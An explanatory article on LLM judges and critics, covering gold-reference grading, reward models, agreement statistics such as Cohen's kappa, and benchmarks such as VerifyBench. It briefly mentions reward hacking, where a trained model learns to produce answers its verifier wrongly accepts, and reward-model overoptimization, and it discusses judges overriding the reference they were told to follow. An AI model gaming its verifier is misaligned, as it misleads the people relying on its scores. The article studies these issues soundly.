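# LLM judges and critics: grading with gold references, grading with reward models, and critique loops

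## LLM judges, critics and how their verdicts are scored

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades the output of another model. It reads a question and one or more candidate answers and returns a verdict, which may be a score, a label such as "correct", or a preference for one answer over another. Developers use LLM judges mainly because human graders are slow and expensive, and because much of what language models write has no single right wording for a simpler program to check against. Researchers often call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge".

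### From counting words to LLM judges

Before LLM judges, automatic grading usually compared the words of a generated text with those of a reference text. The two best-known measures are BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy), introduced in 2002 for machine translation, and ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation), introduced in 2004 for summaries. Both count the words and short phrases that the two texts share, which is quick but a poor way to tell whether they mean the same thing. If the reference is "The patient should stop taking aspirin", the answer "The patient should keep taking aspirin" matches five of the six words but gives the opposite advice. The answer "She needs to come off aspirin" is correct, even though the only word it shares with the reference is "aspirin".

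Researchers documented the weaknesses of metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE long before they had a replacement. *Towards Neural Language Evaluators* (2019) cites reviews that found a low correlation between BLEU and human judgement, and sometimes a negative one in text simplification. Conversation is especially hard to score with such metrics because many different replies to the same remark are acceptable, which *On the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems with Next Utterance Classification* (2016) lists among their drawbacks. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (2016) cites evidence that standard BLEU correlates only weakly with human judgement even with several reference replies. For summaries, *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (2023) reports correlations between ROUGE and human ratings of roughly 0.05 to 0.34, where 1 would be a perfect match. ROUGE did better on data where the human raters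 had also scored summaries by comparing them with a reference, so that result is weak evidence in its favour.

That last study, from March 2023, already tested a chatbot as the grader. Three months later, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared LLM verdicts with human ones on a larger scale, and it made the practice standard. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including writing, mathematics and coding. Six models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs and cast about 3,000 votes. OpenAI's GPT-4 then judged the same pairs. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with these experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. Results were similar on Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public ask two anonymous models a question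 and vote for the better reply.

These figures persuaded many people that an LLM judge could replace a human one, but they need careful interpretation. With ties counted, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 66% of the time, compared with 63% agreement among the experts and 33% for random verdicts. Agreement also rose with the performance gap between the two models being compared, from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for unevenly matched ones. The study measured agreement with human preferences rather than whether the verdicts were correct.

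Later work went in two directions, according to *FairJudge* (2026). Some groups trained models, such as JudgeLM and PandaLM, specifically for judging. Others built judges, such as Prometheus, that follow explicit written criteria.

### What a judge receives and what it returns

An LLM judge can be as simple as a general-purpose model and a prompt of a few lines, like the one *Cortex* (2026) uses for short factual questions. The prompt contains the question, the "gold target" and the predicted answer, and the model replies with a single letter: A for correct, B for incorrect, or C for noncommittal. The design comes from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024. SimpleQA's grading prompt, printed in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), gives examples of each grade, including misspelt names that the judge should accept.

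The "gold target" in such a prompt is a gold reference, meaning an answer that someone has checked and that the judge receives for comparison. A judge with access to one is a gold-reference judge. A reference-free judge sees only the question and the candidate answer or answers. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, express the difference as two functions, where R is the reward or score that comes out:

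| | Reference-free judge | Gold-reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| Function | R(question, answer) | R(question, reference, answer) |
| Task | Estimate how good the answer is | Decide whether the answer matches the reference |
| Usual test of accuracy | Share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score | Share of single answers that get the right label |

A judge that has a reference answer to a mathematics problem mostly needs to recognise equivalent answers, such as "0.5" and "one half". This is much easier than judging without a reference, which requires some way of telling what the solution is. The reference has to exist first, though, and it has to be right.

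Zheng and colleagues also tested a "reference-guided" judge without gold references, using ten mathematics questions. GPT-4 saw the two candidate answers to each question in both orders, making 20 trials. With the ordinary prompt, it marked a wrong answer as correct in 14 trials. When it first solved the problem separately and then saw its own solution as the reference, it did so in 3. Nobody had checked those solutions, so this was a reference-free judge with an extra step. The test is tiny, but it suggests that some of the errors arose because the candidate answers misled GPT-4 on problems it could otherwise solve.

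A reward model outputs a number for how good an answer is, usually after training on pairs of answers in which people or other models have marked the better one. A reward model used to grade, rank or select answers is called a reward-model judge. It scores each answer separately, as *JudgeBench* (2024) explains, and the answer with the higher score wins. Different reward models' scores have no common scale and cannot be compared, so benchmarks test reward models on pairs of answers. Yan and colleagues apply "reward model" to both functions in the table, since either can supply the reward in training, but the term more commonly means a learned model that scores answers without a reference.

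A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with points attached, that the judge applies to an answer. It describes what to look for without giving the answer. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a study of how chatbots reply to users who show signs of psychosis, used seven criteria, including whether the reply stigmatises the user, validates a delusion or fails to refer the user to help. There is no gold reply to such a user, but a rubric can still list what a reply should and shouldn't do.

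A critic is a judge that also explains what is wrong with an answer, so that a person or a model can revise it. Zheng and colleagues describe an early case in which two models had to explain, with three examples, how the US Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life. GPT-4's verdict was that the second answer was better, and its critique was that the first was repetitive and needed clear, accurate examples.

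### Grading one answer or comparing two

An LLM judge can evaluate one answer or several at once, with or without a reference. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) calls judging point-wise when the judge evaluates one candidate answer, pair-wise when it evaluates two and list-wise when it evaluates more. The judge can output a score, a ranking or a selection.

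Single-answer grading requires fewer verdicts when there are many models to compare. To compare 20 models on one question, a judge can grade 20 answers, whereas comparing every pair takes 190 verdicts. But Zheng and colleagues warn that single scores can miss small differences and tend to drift if the judge model changes. Pairwise grading detects small differences better, but it doesn't measure absolute quality, so the better of two wrong answers still wins. Single-answer grading is therefore generally the better choice for checking whether a model's answers are correct. Pairwise grading suits questions such as which of two essays reads better.

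The choice between pairwise and single-answer tests also affects the statistics. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy* that pairwise tests produce balanced labels by construction, because either answer can be the better one, while sets of single answers are often imbalanced. In safety testing, for instance, nearly all replies may be harmless. This imbalance causes most of the difficulty in scoring judges.

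### Two meanings of "gold"

The word "gold" has two easily confused meanings in this literature. In SimpleQA and VerifyBench it refers to a checked answer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, it refers to a model. They studied what happens when a system optimises hard against an imperfect reward model. Human labels for the many answers this required would have cost too much, so they took a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and defined its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels.

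A gold reward model is more clearly called a gold-standard scorer. It has no reference answer and may well be wrong about what people want, but the experiment treats its score as true quality by definition. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), researchers generally choose a scorer much larger than the proxies, to mimic how human preferences go beyond what a small model can capture. "Gold reward" in this line of work therefore measures agreement with a larger model.

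Even checked reference answers can be wrong, and a judge that compares responses to them perfectly will reproduce their errors. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, re-examined SimpleQA and found incorrect reference answers. Removing duplicates and rebalancing topics left 1,218 questions, and they then dropped 145 of these because the question was ambiguous or the sources conflicted.

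Collot and colleagues use "golden set" to mean a collection of answers with human-checked verdicts, used to test the judge itself. This belongs with the first meaning, except that here people have checked the verdict, and the judge does not see it.

### Accuracy, error rates and Cohen's kappa

Suppose 80 of the 100 answers in a golden set are correct. A judge accepts all 80, and also 12 of the 20 wrong ones.

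| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 92 | 8 | 100 |

*Accuracy* is the share of verdicts that are right, which here is (80 + 8) / 100, or 88%. That is only 8 points above the 80% a program would score by accepting everything.

The *false-accept rate* is the share of wrong answers that the judge marks correct, here 12 out of 20, or 60%. The *false-reject rate* is the share of correct answers that it marks wrong, here zero. These two rates describe the judge far better than the 88% does, because they show that it accepts most wrong answers and rejects no correct ones. Many papers use two related terms from medical statistics. If "correct" counts as the positive label, sensitivity is one minus the false-reject rate and specificity is one minus the false-accept rate.

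*Cohen's kappa* measures agreement between two graders after removing the agreement one would expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the judge and the true labels would match if each kept its overall acceptance rate but the verdicts were assigned at random. In the example, the judge accepts 92% of answers and 80% are truly correct, so they would agree on "correct" 0.92 × 0.80 = 73.6% of the time and on "wrong" 0.08 × 0.20 = 1.6% of the time, for a total of 75.2%. Kappa is then (0.88 − 0.752) / (1 − 0.752), or about 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance agreement, which is the score the accept-everything program gets.

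The threshold for acceptable agreement is partly a convention. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) cites 0.60 as a common minimum for strong agreement between human annotators, and notes that many texts set the minimum at 0.80. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), human graders reached 0.80 with one another. The psychosis study found agreement of 0.75 between its best LLM judge and the human consensus, and 0.56 for its weakest. Results on single criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00, so an average can hide a criterion on which the judge is not much use.

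Raw agreement and kappa often differ in real data. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a study with 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59. But chance doesn't explain every such gap. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges and report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 94% agreement and a kappa of 0.88 on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs, but 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.49 on MT-Bench. Much of the MT-Bench gap arises because the 85% excludes pairs that humans called a tie while the kappa includes them, though the paper attributes the gap to chance correction. For two evenly balanced labels, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70. GPT-4's older MT-Bench results with ties included, 66% agreement where chance would give 33%, work out to a kappa of about 0.49. So the judges' main difficulty on MT-Bench seems to be with ties.

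Correlation is another common measure, but *Judge's Verdict* notes that a judge's scores can correlate perfectly with human scores while being consistently too harsh. If the judge gives every answer two points fewer than a person would, the correlation is still 1.

Collot and colleagues object to kappa, arguing that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the true labels are known and that kappa shifts with the mix of correct and wrong answers. The worked example supports the second objection. If the same judge, with the same two error rates, grades 100 answers of which only 10 are correct, it accepts those 10 and 54 of the 90 wrong ones. Accuracy drops to 46% and kappa to about 0.12.

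Their alternative is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the judge's success rates on correct and wrong answers. For this judge it is (100% + 40%) / 2 = 70% on either set. In one of their cases, two judges looked for rule violations in 1,000 replies, 83 of which broke the rules. The first judge caught 63 of the 83 and raised 133 false alarms; the second caught 47 and raised 69. The second judge has higher accuracy (90% against 85%), but the first has higher balanced accuracy (81% against 75%). A program that never reported a violation would have had an accuracy of 91.7%, higher than either judge.

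Balanced accuracy treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad, but one is often worse than the other. Reporting both error rates is more informative than reporting any single figure. Kappa makes most sense when there is no settled truth and the judge is being compared with another fallible grader, such as a person choosing which of two essays they prefer.

### What people use verdicts for

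The oldest use is measuring models: run a judge over a model's answers and report the share it accepts. In the worked example that share is 92%, when the true figure is 80%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to undo the distortion with a formula from 1978:

true pass rate = (measured pass rate − false-accept rate) / (1 − false-accept rate − false-reject rate)

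Here that is (0.92 − 0.60) / 0.40, which gives back 80%. The error rates have to come from answers that people have also graded, and a reasonably narrow margin of error may require a couple of hundred of them. A weak judge widens the margin, because dividing by 0.40 multiplies any error in the measured pass rate by 2.5. The correction also assumes that the judge errs at the same rates on the new answers as on the ones people graded. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that if the rates differ between two models being compared, using the same correction for both can put the wrong model ahead.

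Developers also use verdicts to choose or reward answers. In best-of-N, a system samples N answers and keeps the one the judge scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the score becomes the reward that the model is trained to increase. A formula that corrects an average for the judge's errors can't correct an individual choice. When only 10 answers in 100 are correct, the judge in the example accepts 64, and 54 of those are wrong. A false-accept rate that is tolerable for measuring a strong model can be too high for picking out the rare good answer to a hard question.

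The remaining use is guiding revision, where a critic's comments go back to the model that wrote the answer. When this repeats over many rounds, it is called a critique loop. A critic that rejects a wrong answer is counted as accurate, but it can still do harm by blaming the wrong step, because the model may then rewrite a part that was correct.

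## Grading against a gold reference

A gold-reference judge has to find the final answer in a response, decide whether it means the same as the reference, and return a label. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, write the procedure as one function:

verdict = ψ(ε(question, response), reference)

The inner function, ε, collects every possible answer in the response, scores each for how well it fits the question and keeps the one with the highest score. The outer function, ψ, compares that answer with the reference and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

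Finding the final answer can be difficult because reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, often state intermediate results and later change them. One question in VerifyBench, the benchmark by Yan and colleagues, is how many positive and negative integers 12 is a multiple of. The reference answer is 12. The response correctly finds six positive and six negative integers but gives 6 as its final answer, so it should be marked wrong. A judge that looked at the working instead of the last line could easily accept it.

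The comparison function ψ depends on the kind of answer. For mathematics, it repairs small notation errors, simplifies both expressions, aligns the units and checks whether the results are identical. For symbols, it converts variants such as "alpha" and "α" to one form. For ordinary language, it measures how similar the two texts are in meaning and accepts the answer if the similarity is above a threshold. Someone has to choose that threshold, so whether two texts match is partly a matter of judgement.

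An LLM judge combines these steps. It reads the question, reference and response together and produces a label, sometimes after writing out its reasoning. The formula still helps diagnose a bad verdict, because a judge that picks out the wrong answer from the response needs a different fix from one that compares answers badly.

### Answers that are hard to match

Whether two formulas count as the same answer depends on the question. Suppose the task is to simplify (x² − 1)/(x − 1) and the reference is x + 1. A response that repeats the original fraction is mathematically equivalent to the reference (except at x = 1) but hasn't done the task. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) includes this case among more than 30 recurring error patterns, since both LLMs and algebra tools tend to accept any equivalent formula. Conversely, Yan and colleagues found that when a question doesn't ask for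 a simplified form, judges often reject an unsimplified answer because it looks different from the reference, without working out whether the two are equal.

Lists cause similar trouble. The solutions "1, −2" and "−2, 1" are the same answer to an equation, but judges often mark the reordered version wrong. But order does matter in a sorting task. In one VerifyBench example, a response that should sort 19 words puts 17 in the right order and omits "cortex" and "foot". A judge will notice the omission only by checking the words one by one. When a reference lists several acceptable answers, a response needs to match only one.

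In some cases the human label is debatable. One question says that Zoe picked five apples and six remain on the tree, and asks for the difference. The reference is 1 and the response is −1. The annotators accepted the response, but a judge from OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss family rejected it. Another of the family's listed errors involves a problem whose answer is a lower bound of (√5 + 1)/2. The response gave √((3 + √5)/2), and the judge accepted it after showing that the two numbers are equal. Squaring the first number confirms this, so the human label seems to be wrong.

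Liu and colleagues use a third label, "Invalid", alongside "correct" and "incorrect". It covers responses that break off, repeat themselves endlessly or refuse to answer, as well as ambiguous questions and wrong references. Invalid cases make up about 7% of their test set. The label stops a bad reference from counting against a model that answered correctly. But it mixes faults in the question with faults in the response, and a developer would probably want to count refusals separately from wrong references.

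### Rules, prompted models and trained verifiers

The judge that needs the least compute is a rule-based matcher, which isn't an LLM. It searches for text in a fixed pattern, such as whatever follows "The answer is", and compares that text with the reference. Math-Verify, a widely used matcher for mathematics, can also test whether two formulas are equivalent. These matchers are fast and predictable, but they fail when a response uses an unexpected format, and Chen and colleagues note that many can't match "one hundred" with "100".

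A prompted LLM handles such variations much better. The VerifyBench prompt tells the judge to compare only the final results, ignore mistakes in the working and not check the answer for itself. But how well the judge performs depends on the wording of the prompt. Liu and colleagues found no single prompt that worked well on all their datasets, and one set of Chinese questions needed its own prompt in Chinese.

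The third option is a trained verifier, usually a small LLM fine-tuned for this one task. xVerify is a family of 14 such models, the smallest with half a billion parameters. Chen and colleagues collected responses from 19 models on 24 datasets and had GPT-4o label each one twice, using different prompts. People then checked the harder mathematics problems, any response whose two labels differed, and everything in the test sets. The researchers also rewrote many answers in equivalent forms, for example by changing option letters to numerals, so the verifier would learn to ignore the format.

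CompassVerifier's training concentrates on disputed cases. Liu and colleagues gathered over 1.3 million responses and had three models of different sizes judge them. They discarded every response the three agreed on, because even a weak judge could handle it. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, then judged the remaining responses with several prompts. The team added a response to the training pool if DeepSeek-V3's verdicts agreed, and people labelled the others, mostly for the test set. The team also added alternative versions of formulas, which they checked with algebra software, and examples modelled on the errors they had seen.

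### How accurate gold-reference judges are

Yan and colleagues tested all three approaches on VerifyBench. They took questions with reference answers from 41 sources in mathematics, logic and general reasoning, leaving out proofs and open-ended questions. They sorted the questions into four answer types, sampled 2,000 of each, and had 22 models answer all 8,000. An LLM gave the answers provisional labels. At least two people then checked the labels of four answers per question, and a more senior annotator settled disagreements. The final benchmark has 1,000 questions, 250 of each type, each with one correct and one wrong answer, so guessing scores 50%.

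VerifyBench-Hard consists of 1,000 answers on which LLM judges disagreed. Eighteen models produced about 1.45 million answers, and five LLMs judged them. The researchers sampled 2,000 of the answers on which the judges split three to two, had people label them, and dropped unsuitable ones. The table shows the accuracy of selected judges in per cent.

| Judge | Numbers | Expressions | Multiple choice | Text | All | Hard set |
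|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify (rules) | 85.6 | 75.6 | 55.0 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.8 | 63.6 | 56.8 | 57.6 | 61.0 | 33.9 |
| GPT-4o | 94.8 | 90.2 | 96.8 | 90.8 | 93.2 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6 | 94.0 | 99.0 | 92.6 | 95.8 | 71.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 98.0 | 94.8 | 99.2 | 91.4 | 95.9 | 87.9 |
| xVerify-8B (trained) | 93.8 | 89.6 | 95.2 | 89.2 | 92.0 | 83.1 |
| CompassVerifier-32B (trained) | 94.2 | 89.8 | 96.8 | 89.4 | 92.6 | 87.9 |

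On the ordinary set, good general-purpose LLMs get about 95% of verdicts right. Very small LLMs do badly even when given the reference answer. Averages for a whole answer type also hide differences within it. GPT-4o was right on 97% of integers, but only 87% of answers with several values and 78% of equations.

The trained verifiers did slightly worse than GPT-4o on VerifyBench, although Chen and colleagues report that xVerify models with 3 billion parameters or more beat GPT-4o on the team's own test sets. Those tests partly resembled xVerify's training data, so the VerifyBench result is probably the better guide to performance on new material. An 8-billion-parameter model that scores within a point or two of GPT-4o is still useful when a training run needs millions of verdicts.

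The hard-set scores are harder to interpret because 709 of the 1,000 answers are wrong. A program that rejected every answer would score 70.9%, barely less than GPT-4o. The highest score is 87.9%, a tie between gpt-oss-120b and CompassVerifier-32B (the paper's running text still gives an older maximum of 72.4%). The imbalance also explains why Math-Verify seems to improve on harder material. Its 51.6% on text answers in the ordinary set is close to what a program would get by rejecting everything, and rejecting everything scores far higher on the hard set. Balanced accuracy, or separate error rates for correct and wrong answers, would have been more informative.

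The selection method also disadvantages general-purpose LLMs. The five judges used to pick the hard set split three to two on every answer in it, so their original verdicts could average at most 60% accuracy. When the researchers tested them again, they averaged 61%. Models that behave like those five will tend to score badly too, whereas the rules and the trained verifiers had no part in the selection. Much of xVerify-8B's lead over GPT-4o comes from multiple-choice questions, where it scored 93% against GPT-4o's 75%. GPT-4o was slightly ahead on numerical answers.

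### What the reference contributes

To measure how much the reference helps, Yan and colleagues reran the ordinary test without it. The accuracy of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, fell from 95.8% to 78.9%, a fivefold increase in its error rate. Qwen3-8B fell from 94.0% to 75.8%. The weakest models lost less. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 61.0% to 55.4%, and the 1-billion-parameter Llama didn't get worse.

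Giving a small judge a reference helped more than switching to a much larger judge. Qwen3-4B scored 92.0% with a reference, while Qwen3-235B, which has almost 60 times as many parameters, scored 80.2% without one. Without a reference, even the largest model tested often couldn't tell a wrong solution from a right one on these questions.

The researchers also gave six reward models the same pairs of answers without references and checked whether the correct answer got the higher score. The four general-purpose models ranked 62% to 70% of the pairs correctly, and the two domain-specific models ranked 76% and 78% correctly. The general-purpose models had scored 88% to 93% on RewardBench, so a high RewardBench score is weak evidence that a reward model can spot a wrong answer to a reasoning problem.

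These pairwise figures are not directly comparable with the single-answer accuracies above. Ranking a pair is, if anything, easier than grading a single answer, because one of the two answers is always correct and the reward model needs no cutoff score for correctness. A judge that only labelled answers correct or incorrect, and chose at random when both got the same label, would score the same on both tests here. The difference in format is therefore unlikely to explain the reward models' lower scores.

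A judge's accuracy on a benchmark matters most if it predicts how well training works when the judge's verdicts serve as rewards. Yan and colleagues checked this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with five different verifiers, including Math-Verify and gpt-oss-20b. Accurate verifiers such as gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4B led to clear gains on three mathematics tests, while less accurate ones sometimes made the model worse. In a second experiment, the verifiers filtered solutions for another model to learn from, and gpt-oss-20b again gave better results than the less accurate Llama-3.1-8B. The paper presents these results as curves, without final figures, and they cover only a few verifiers. They support a general link between accuracy and training results but don't show how much a given gain in accuracy improves training. The researchers also acknowledge that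 VerifyBench can't detect reward hacking, in which a model learns to produce answers that its verifier wrongly accepts.

### When the reference contradicts the judge

In VerifyBench the reference is nearly always right, so a judge loses little accuracy by relying on its own knowledge. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the judge's knowledge and the reference conflict. They took questions from four factual datasets and replaced each reference with a wrong one. In a random swap, the new reference was another answer of the same type from the same dataset. For example, the reference answer for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* changed from Shere Khan to Bing Russell, an American actor. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a mistake that a person might make, such as saying that Iceland consists of a series of glaciers instead of volcanoes.

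Each question also had two candidate answers, one matching the original reference and one matching the swapped reference. A judge that follows the reference should accept the answer that matches it and reject the other. The researchers subtracted accuracy under the swapped reference from accuracy under the original reference, and they call the difference the reference-polarity accuracy gap. A judge that always follows the reference has a gap of zero. The thirteen judges used the SimpleQA grading prompt.

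The largest gaps came from random swaps on SciQ, a set of school science questions. GPT-4o fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The table below gives these results in per cent for seven judges. The last two columns break down accuracy under the swapped reference, and a judge that followed the reference perfectly would score 100 in both. ("Thinking" marks the reasoning version of a model.)

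| Judge | Original reference | Swapped reference | Accepts the matching answer | Rejects the other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 14.0 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.7 | 35.1 | 47.1 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 99.1 | 54.7 | 18.3 | 91.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 98.3 | 58.3 | 92.7 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 14.7 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 99.0 | 85.2 | 94.4 | 74.6 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 98.8 | 91.8 |

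Lee and colleagues emphasise that judges reject answers that match the reference, which GPT-4o did 86% of the time. Their table also shows that Qwen3-4B-Thinking accepted most matching answers, but 76% of the time it also accepted the factually true answer that contradicted the reference. These are different problems for a developer, because rejecting matching answers makes a model's score too low and accepting contradictory ones makes it too high.

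Several results suggest that the judges were relying on what they had learned in training. The gap almost disappeared when the swapped-in answer was the one the judge itself would have given. It was wider when the swapped name belonged to a famous person than to an obscure one, and narrower for facts that change quickly. Plausible swaps usually hurt performance less than random ones, though GPT-4o still lost 22 points on SciQ.

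Prompting helped only a little. Explicitly telling GPT-4o to use only the reference cut its gap on the random SciQ swaps from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking for step-by-step reasoning widened the gap to 66.2, because the model generated reasons why the reference was wrong. On plausible swaps, the same request narrowed the gap from 22.0 points to 17.8.

The paper's figures suggest that stronger models have largely overcome the problem, although the paper concludes that it persists as models become more capable. That conclusion holds for size among models that don't reason before answering, since Qwen2.5-32B had a wider gap than Qwen2.5-7B on another of the datasets. But Qwen3-30B's gap on the SciQ swaps was 49 points, and its reasoning version's was 14. Size also helped among the reasoning models, since the 4-billion-parameter version had a gap of 40 points. GPT-5, from August 2025 and the newest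 judge in the study, had a gap of under 3 points on all four datasets. The improvement may come from the reasoning itself or from better training in following instructions, and the study can't separate the two.

### Whether a judge should follow a wrong reference

Lee and colleagues argue that a judge should always follow the reference because its instructions require it. The reference is also more reliable than the judge's memory when facts have changed since the judge was trained, when the right answer varies by region, or when a dataset uses invented facts to test whether a model can work from what it reads. If a judge sometimes overrides the reference, its scores are hard to interpret, since nobody can tell which questions it graded by its own standard.

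But references are sometimes wrong, as the errors in SimpleQA showed, and if a judge follows them anyway and its verdicts are the reward in training, the model will learn the mistakes. The swapped-reference study counts it as a failure when a judge rejects Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy, even though the judge is right about the book.

How often references are wrong matters a great deal here. Without a reference, Qwen3-32B got 21% of its VerifyBench verdicts wrong, so ignoring references altogether would pay off only if roughly a fifth or more of them were bad. Few carefully checked datasets are that poor. Overriding only the references that a judge is sure are wrong could work better, but that requires its confidence to be justified. (*No Free Labels*, covered in the next section but one, compares the effects of expert-written, wrong and self-written references.)

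A sensible compromise is for the judge to follow the reference in its verdict and separately flag any reference that looks wrong, so that a person can check it. The SimpleQA prompt doesn't allow this because the judge can reply only with one of three letters. The "Invalid" label in CompassVerifier comes closer, but a developer would still need to know whether the judge used it because of a problem with the question or the response.

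### Rubrics for open-ended answers

Essays and long explanations have no single right answer to match, so judges often grade them with a rubric. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues at RAND, 2026) compares five ways of doing this on four sets of responses that experts had already scored. The sets contain school essays, replies to harmful requests, answers to specialised biology questions and records of AI agents trying to order DNA.

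The simplest method puts the whole rubric into one prompt and asks for a score. The alternatives were more elaborate:

- Metaprompting has a model rewrite the rubric in more detail before grading starts.
- The list-of-items method asks for a separate yes-or-no verdict on each item and adds up the results.
- Criteria decomposition splits a general rubric into weighted sub-criteria.
- Prompt optimisation uses a program called DSPy to search for the wording that gives the lowest error on synthetic examples.

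The measure is the average distance between the judge's score and the experts' score, as a fraction of the scale. On the essays, which experts scored from 1 to 6, an error of 0.13 is about two-thirds of a point. These are the results for GPT-4.1:

| Responses | Single rubric | Split into parts | Metaprompting | DSPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 0.134 | 0.136 (criteria) | 0.131 | 0.202 |
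| Replies to harmful requests | 0.098 | 0.235 (criteria) | 0.436 | 0.469 |
| Biology answers | 0.120 | 0.144 (items) | 0.129 | 0.122 |
| DNA-ordering records | 0.038 | 0.086 (items) | 0.133 | 0.188 |

The single rubric was clearly best on the harmful requests and the DNA records, where more elaborate methods did much worse. On the essays and biology answers, most of the differences are too small to mean much. The single rubric isn't always better, since smaller models sometimes did better grading one item at a time. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on the biology answers fell from 0.263 to 0.155 with the list-of-items method, perhaps because a small model struggles to keep track of many criteria at once.

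Dev and colleagues' headline result is that the single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points. That reduction is relative to two weak baseline judges, GPT-4.1 nano and an older fine-tuned model called Prometheus, so it is of little use for comparing the five methods with one another. Prometheus had an error of 0.346 on the harmful requests. The RAND team thinks the main reason for its poor performance is that it was built on a Llama 2-class model.

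The team also compared GPT-4.1 with a few people who had no special expertise. Three administrative assistants graded 47 essays each, and three research assistants graded all 48 biology answers. After adjusting for differences between graders, GPT-4.1's error was 3 percentage points lower than theirs on the essays and 1.5 points lower on the biology answers, though the second difference was not statistically significant. A person took five hours to grade 47 essays, at a cost of about $300, while GPT-4.1 took ten seconds and cost 19 cents. The accuracy comparison is only suggestive because there were so few graders, but GPT-4.1 would still be far cheaper than people paid at crowd-worker rates.

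The study left out reasoning models because of their cost and less repeatable output, so newer judges may do better. Any improvement may be small, because the lowest error on each set was already between 0.04 and 0.12, and some of that error could come from mistakes or disagreements in the expert scores.

Rubrics also vary in how specific they are. The essay rubric describes good essays in general, but each biology question has its own list of up to 22 items that a good answer should contain. Such a list works much like a gold reference split into pieces, and someone with the right expertise has to write one for every question.

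### References adapted to each response

A reference can still help with open-ended work if it is close enough to the response. *RevisEval* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) has an LLM revise each response into a better version, which the judge then uses as the reference. To compare two responses, the method picks one at random to revise and uses the other as guidance.

Grading a response against a tidied-up version of itself, rather than a human-written reference, is meant to avoid penalising a good response for being different. In one test, a model had to write an ending for a story about a two-year-old eating an apple. The child chokes at a party in the human reference, but drops some apples in the model's response. People gave the response 3.8. GPT-4 gave it 1 when comparing it with the human reference and 3 when comparing it with the tidied-up version.

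The next table shows how well GPT-4's scores agreed with human ratings on four tasks, measured by Kendall's correlation, which compares two rankings. A value of 100 means perfect agreement.

| Task | No reference | Human-written reference | Adapted reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 31.8 | 32.6 | 33.6 |
| Translation | 34.6 | 41.5 | 40.7 |
| Describing data in words | 38.0 | 37.4 | 37.9 |
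| Story endings | 23.8 | 17.6 | 25.1 |

Human references improved the grading of translations but worsened the grading of stories, since good stories resemble one another less than good translations of a sentence do. The decline was larger for a fine-tuned Llama judge, whose correlation on stories fell from 25.7 to 8.8. Adapted references avoided this loss, but they were only slightly better than no reference on every task except translation.

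Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-4 as a judge on three sets of paired responses to instructions. Its average accuracy rose from 74.9% without a reference to 78.1% with an adapted one. Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gain, because taking a majority vote of three judgments per pair, without a reference, helped less.

Nobody has checked an adapted reference, so it is not a gold reference. If the model that revises a response can't produce the right answer, it may leave a factual error in place, and the response will then agree with the reference when the judge compares them. On LLMBar, a set of instructions that usually have one precise correct response, GPT-4 did slightly better with its own fresh answer as the reference (79.9%) than with an adapted reference (79.0%). Adapted references therefore seem best suited to tasks such as storytelling, where many different responses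 can be equally good.

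## Reward models as judges

Without a reference answer, a reward model can still learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. Developers usually start with an ordinary LLM and replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single numerical score for the question and answer together. Training then adjusts the model until the answers people preferred tend to score higher.

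### Learning from pairs of answers

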